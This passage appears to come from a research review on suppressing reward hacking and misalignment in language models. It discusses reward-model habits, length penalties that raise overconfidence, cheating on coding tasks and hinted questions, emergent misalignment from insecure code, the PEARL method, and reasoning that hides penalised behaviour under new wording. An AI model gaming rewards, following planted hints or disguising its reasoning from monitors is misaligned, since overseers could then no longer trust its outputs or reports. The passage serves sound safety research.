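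The total number of habits is better evidence against full substitution. Baldo and colleagues tested both final counseling models on new conversations and counted how many of the 20 listed habits each reply showed. The model trained without penalties averaged more than four per reply, while the one trained with Dynalize averaged fewer than two. If the model had swapped each listed habit for another on the list, the two averages would have been closer.

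Without penalties, the average had almost tripled during training, so it must have started at around one and a half. Dynalize therefore seems to have done more to keep the habits from increasing than to remove them. The count also leaves out habits that GLM 5.2 never identified, and it uses the same judge as the training penalties, so it would be too low for a model that had learned to evade that judge.

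One of MindEval's five ratings covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure, so it partly checks for unlisted habits. At the end of training, this rating was 2.52 without penalties and 3.66 with Dynalize, by far the largest difference among the five. A new habit that had spread through most replies would probably have lowered the rating.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the better reply triggered no penalty and the worse one triggered at least one, then trained a new counseling model against the corrected reward model. Quality again rose and then fell while the score kept rising.

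They report that the habits in this run were mostly different from the original ones. But at least six of the 15 new penalties describe familiar habits, including stacked questions, restatements and unrequested explanations. Retraining had evidently not removed the reward for all of these. One new penalty targets replies as short as "Night.", whereas many earlier penalties targeted padding. The new pairs may have taught the reward model to favour brevity too strongly.

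### When a length penalty makes a model overconfident

A simpler experiment gives more direct evidence that a penalty can shift a problem elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with a penalty on length:

r = r(RM) − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The table shows the results without the penalty and at its highest setting.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
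|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty worked as intended on length, but the model became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, however, didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have missed the problem.

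Lamparth and colleagues explain the rise in stated confidence by noting that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to favour confident answers. Confidence would then replace length as a way to earn reward, but not as something useful to the reader. This explains the rise well, but the rise is small. The drop in accuracy is much larger and could have a simpler cause, since shorter answers may have given the model less room to work out the facts.

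They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another. The same reward model and penalty can produce different outcomes when used to train different models. A developer has to train a model and then measure both its quality and the habits that weren't penalised. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced.

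By this standard, Dynalize's benchmark results are good evidence that its penalties improved quality overall. They don't rule out what Lamparth and colleagues call contaminated success, where quality improves but another bad habit grows.

### Penalties with less room for substitutes

Some penalties cover a behaviour in whatever form it appears. *Countdown-Code* (2026) applies a fixed penalty whenever a model cheats on a coding task, using information about the true goal to detect the cheating. The penalty reduced cheating without harming legitimate performance, and the improvement carried over to other coding tests. As the penalty increased, the cheating rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on one test and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another.

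Developers can also change how the rewards combine. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned separate points for correct answers and good behaviour, and learned to collect the behaviour points without getting more answers right. The book argues that changing how much each reward counts would just move the problem, and proposes rewarding good behaviour only when the answer is correct. This works for mathematics but not for counselling, where nobody can check every reply against a right answer.

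Penalties on particular words leave much more room for substitutes. The language model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) earned a smaller reward for a correct answer if it contained words such as "wait" and "hmm". Near the end of training, its mathematics answers contained an average of 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The difference per thousand characters was proportionally smaller (0.21 compared with 0.75), so much of the drop came from shorter answers. Counts of the penalised words can't show whether the model used different words to check its work.

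### Training a model to recover from a bad start

A habit that disappears during training can also return later. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two kinds of model made to misbehave. One cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The other had learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

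He and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning does little to train a model to recover partway through a bad answer, because it trains only on answers the model writes from the beginning. Once the model usually starts well, it rarely reaches the middle of a bad answer. For example, if a model cheats 5% of the time and writes four answers per question, only about 19% of groups contain any cheating, and the rest provide no training against it. The model could still cheat if something later made a bad start likely again, just as an unlearned model could still supply an author's name after a prompt gave it the opening words.

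Their method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), supplies the bad starts:

1. Before training, collect answers from the misbehaving model and keep those that show the unwanted behaviour.
2. Cut them off at random points.
3. Have the model in training continue some of these fragments, while also answering some questions from the beginning.
4. Reward only the newly written text, and compare each continuation with others from the same starting point.

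For example, a fragment might end just after the model mentions a hint that the answer is E. The model receives +1 if it then gives the correct answer, D, and −1 if it follows the hint.

The table shows how often the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model cheated after three kinds of training. Cheating here means switching from a correct answer to the wrong one in the hint. The last two columns show how often it cheated after further training on either cheating examples or unrelated reasoning problems.

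| Method | After suppression | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The misbehaving model had cheated on 70.3% of questions, and the original model, before being taught to cheat, on 26.1%. Even after 2,000 cheating examples, the PEARL model followed hints less often than the original did. The last column resembles benign relearning, since some cheating returned after training on new data that contained none.

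On the smaller Qwen3 4B, however, fine-tuning on honest answers held up better than PEARL after 2,000 cheating examples. He et al. attribute this to the narrow trigger, which let them write training examples aimed directly at it.

### Durable suppression and removal

PEARL's advantage was larger for the model trained on insecure code. This table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after further training on the insecure-code data (three passes, 18,000 examples in total). Before both kinds of reinforcement learning, the model had a short round of fine-tuning on safe answers.

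| Model | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original, never made to misbehave | 1.5% | 26.5% |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.7% |

All three suppressed models ended up less harmful than the original. This is encouraging for a developer, because misbehaviour that was only hidden might return faster than the original model could learn it. But as with unlearned facts, slow relearning doesn't prove removal, since the models may only have become harder to retrain. A better comparison would be to give the original model the same PEARL training and then the insecure code.

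PEARL also used up to three times as many answers per question as ordinary reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison without the fine-tuning round, ordinary reinforcement learning ended at 3.22% harmful answers with 8 answers per question and 1.50% with 24, so the extra answers explain some of the improvement. With the same 24 answers per question, PEARL ended at 0.12%.

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that penalising certain wording in written reasoning has led models to keep the behaviour but word it differently. He et al. checked whether the hints still influenced the reasoning when the final answer was correct. In a test with 30 questions, the cheating model's reasoning behind correct final answers pointed to the planted answer 33% of the time. This fell to 7% or less with every suppression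 method and to about zero with PEARL. The test is small, but it gives some evidence that the models had changed more than the final letter.

Penalties on a model's internal features can also lose their effect. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment by penalising the features linked to it during fine-tuning. Misalignment gradually returned with longer training, even under strong penalties. This also happened when the researchers froze every layer after the penalised one, so changes in the remaining layers were enough to restore it.

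Suppressed behaviour can also return without further training if the prompt resembles the original training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. When a prompt asked it to fill in a Python template, it gave harmful answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time.

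Mixing the two kinds of data in one round of training produced a much larger difference. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were harmful, but the figure rose to 25.0% with the Python template. He et al. used ordinary open-ended questions to test the models trained on insecure code. Repeating those tests with a coding template would show whether PEARL also suppresses the behaviour in the setting where the model learned it.
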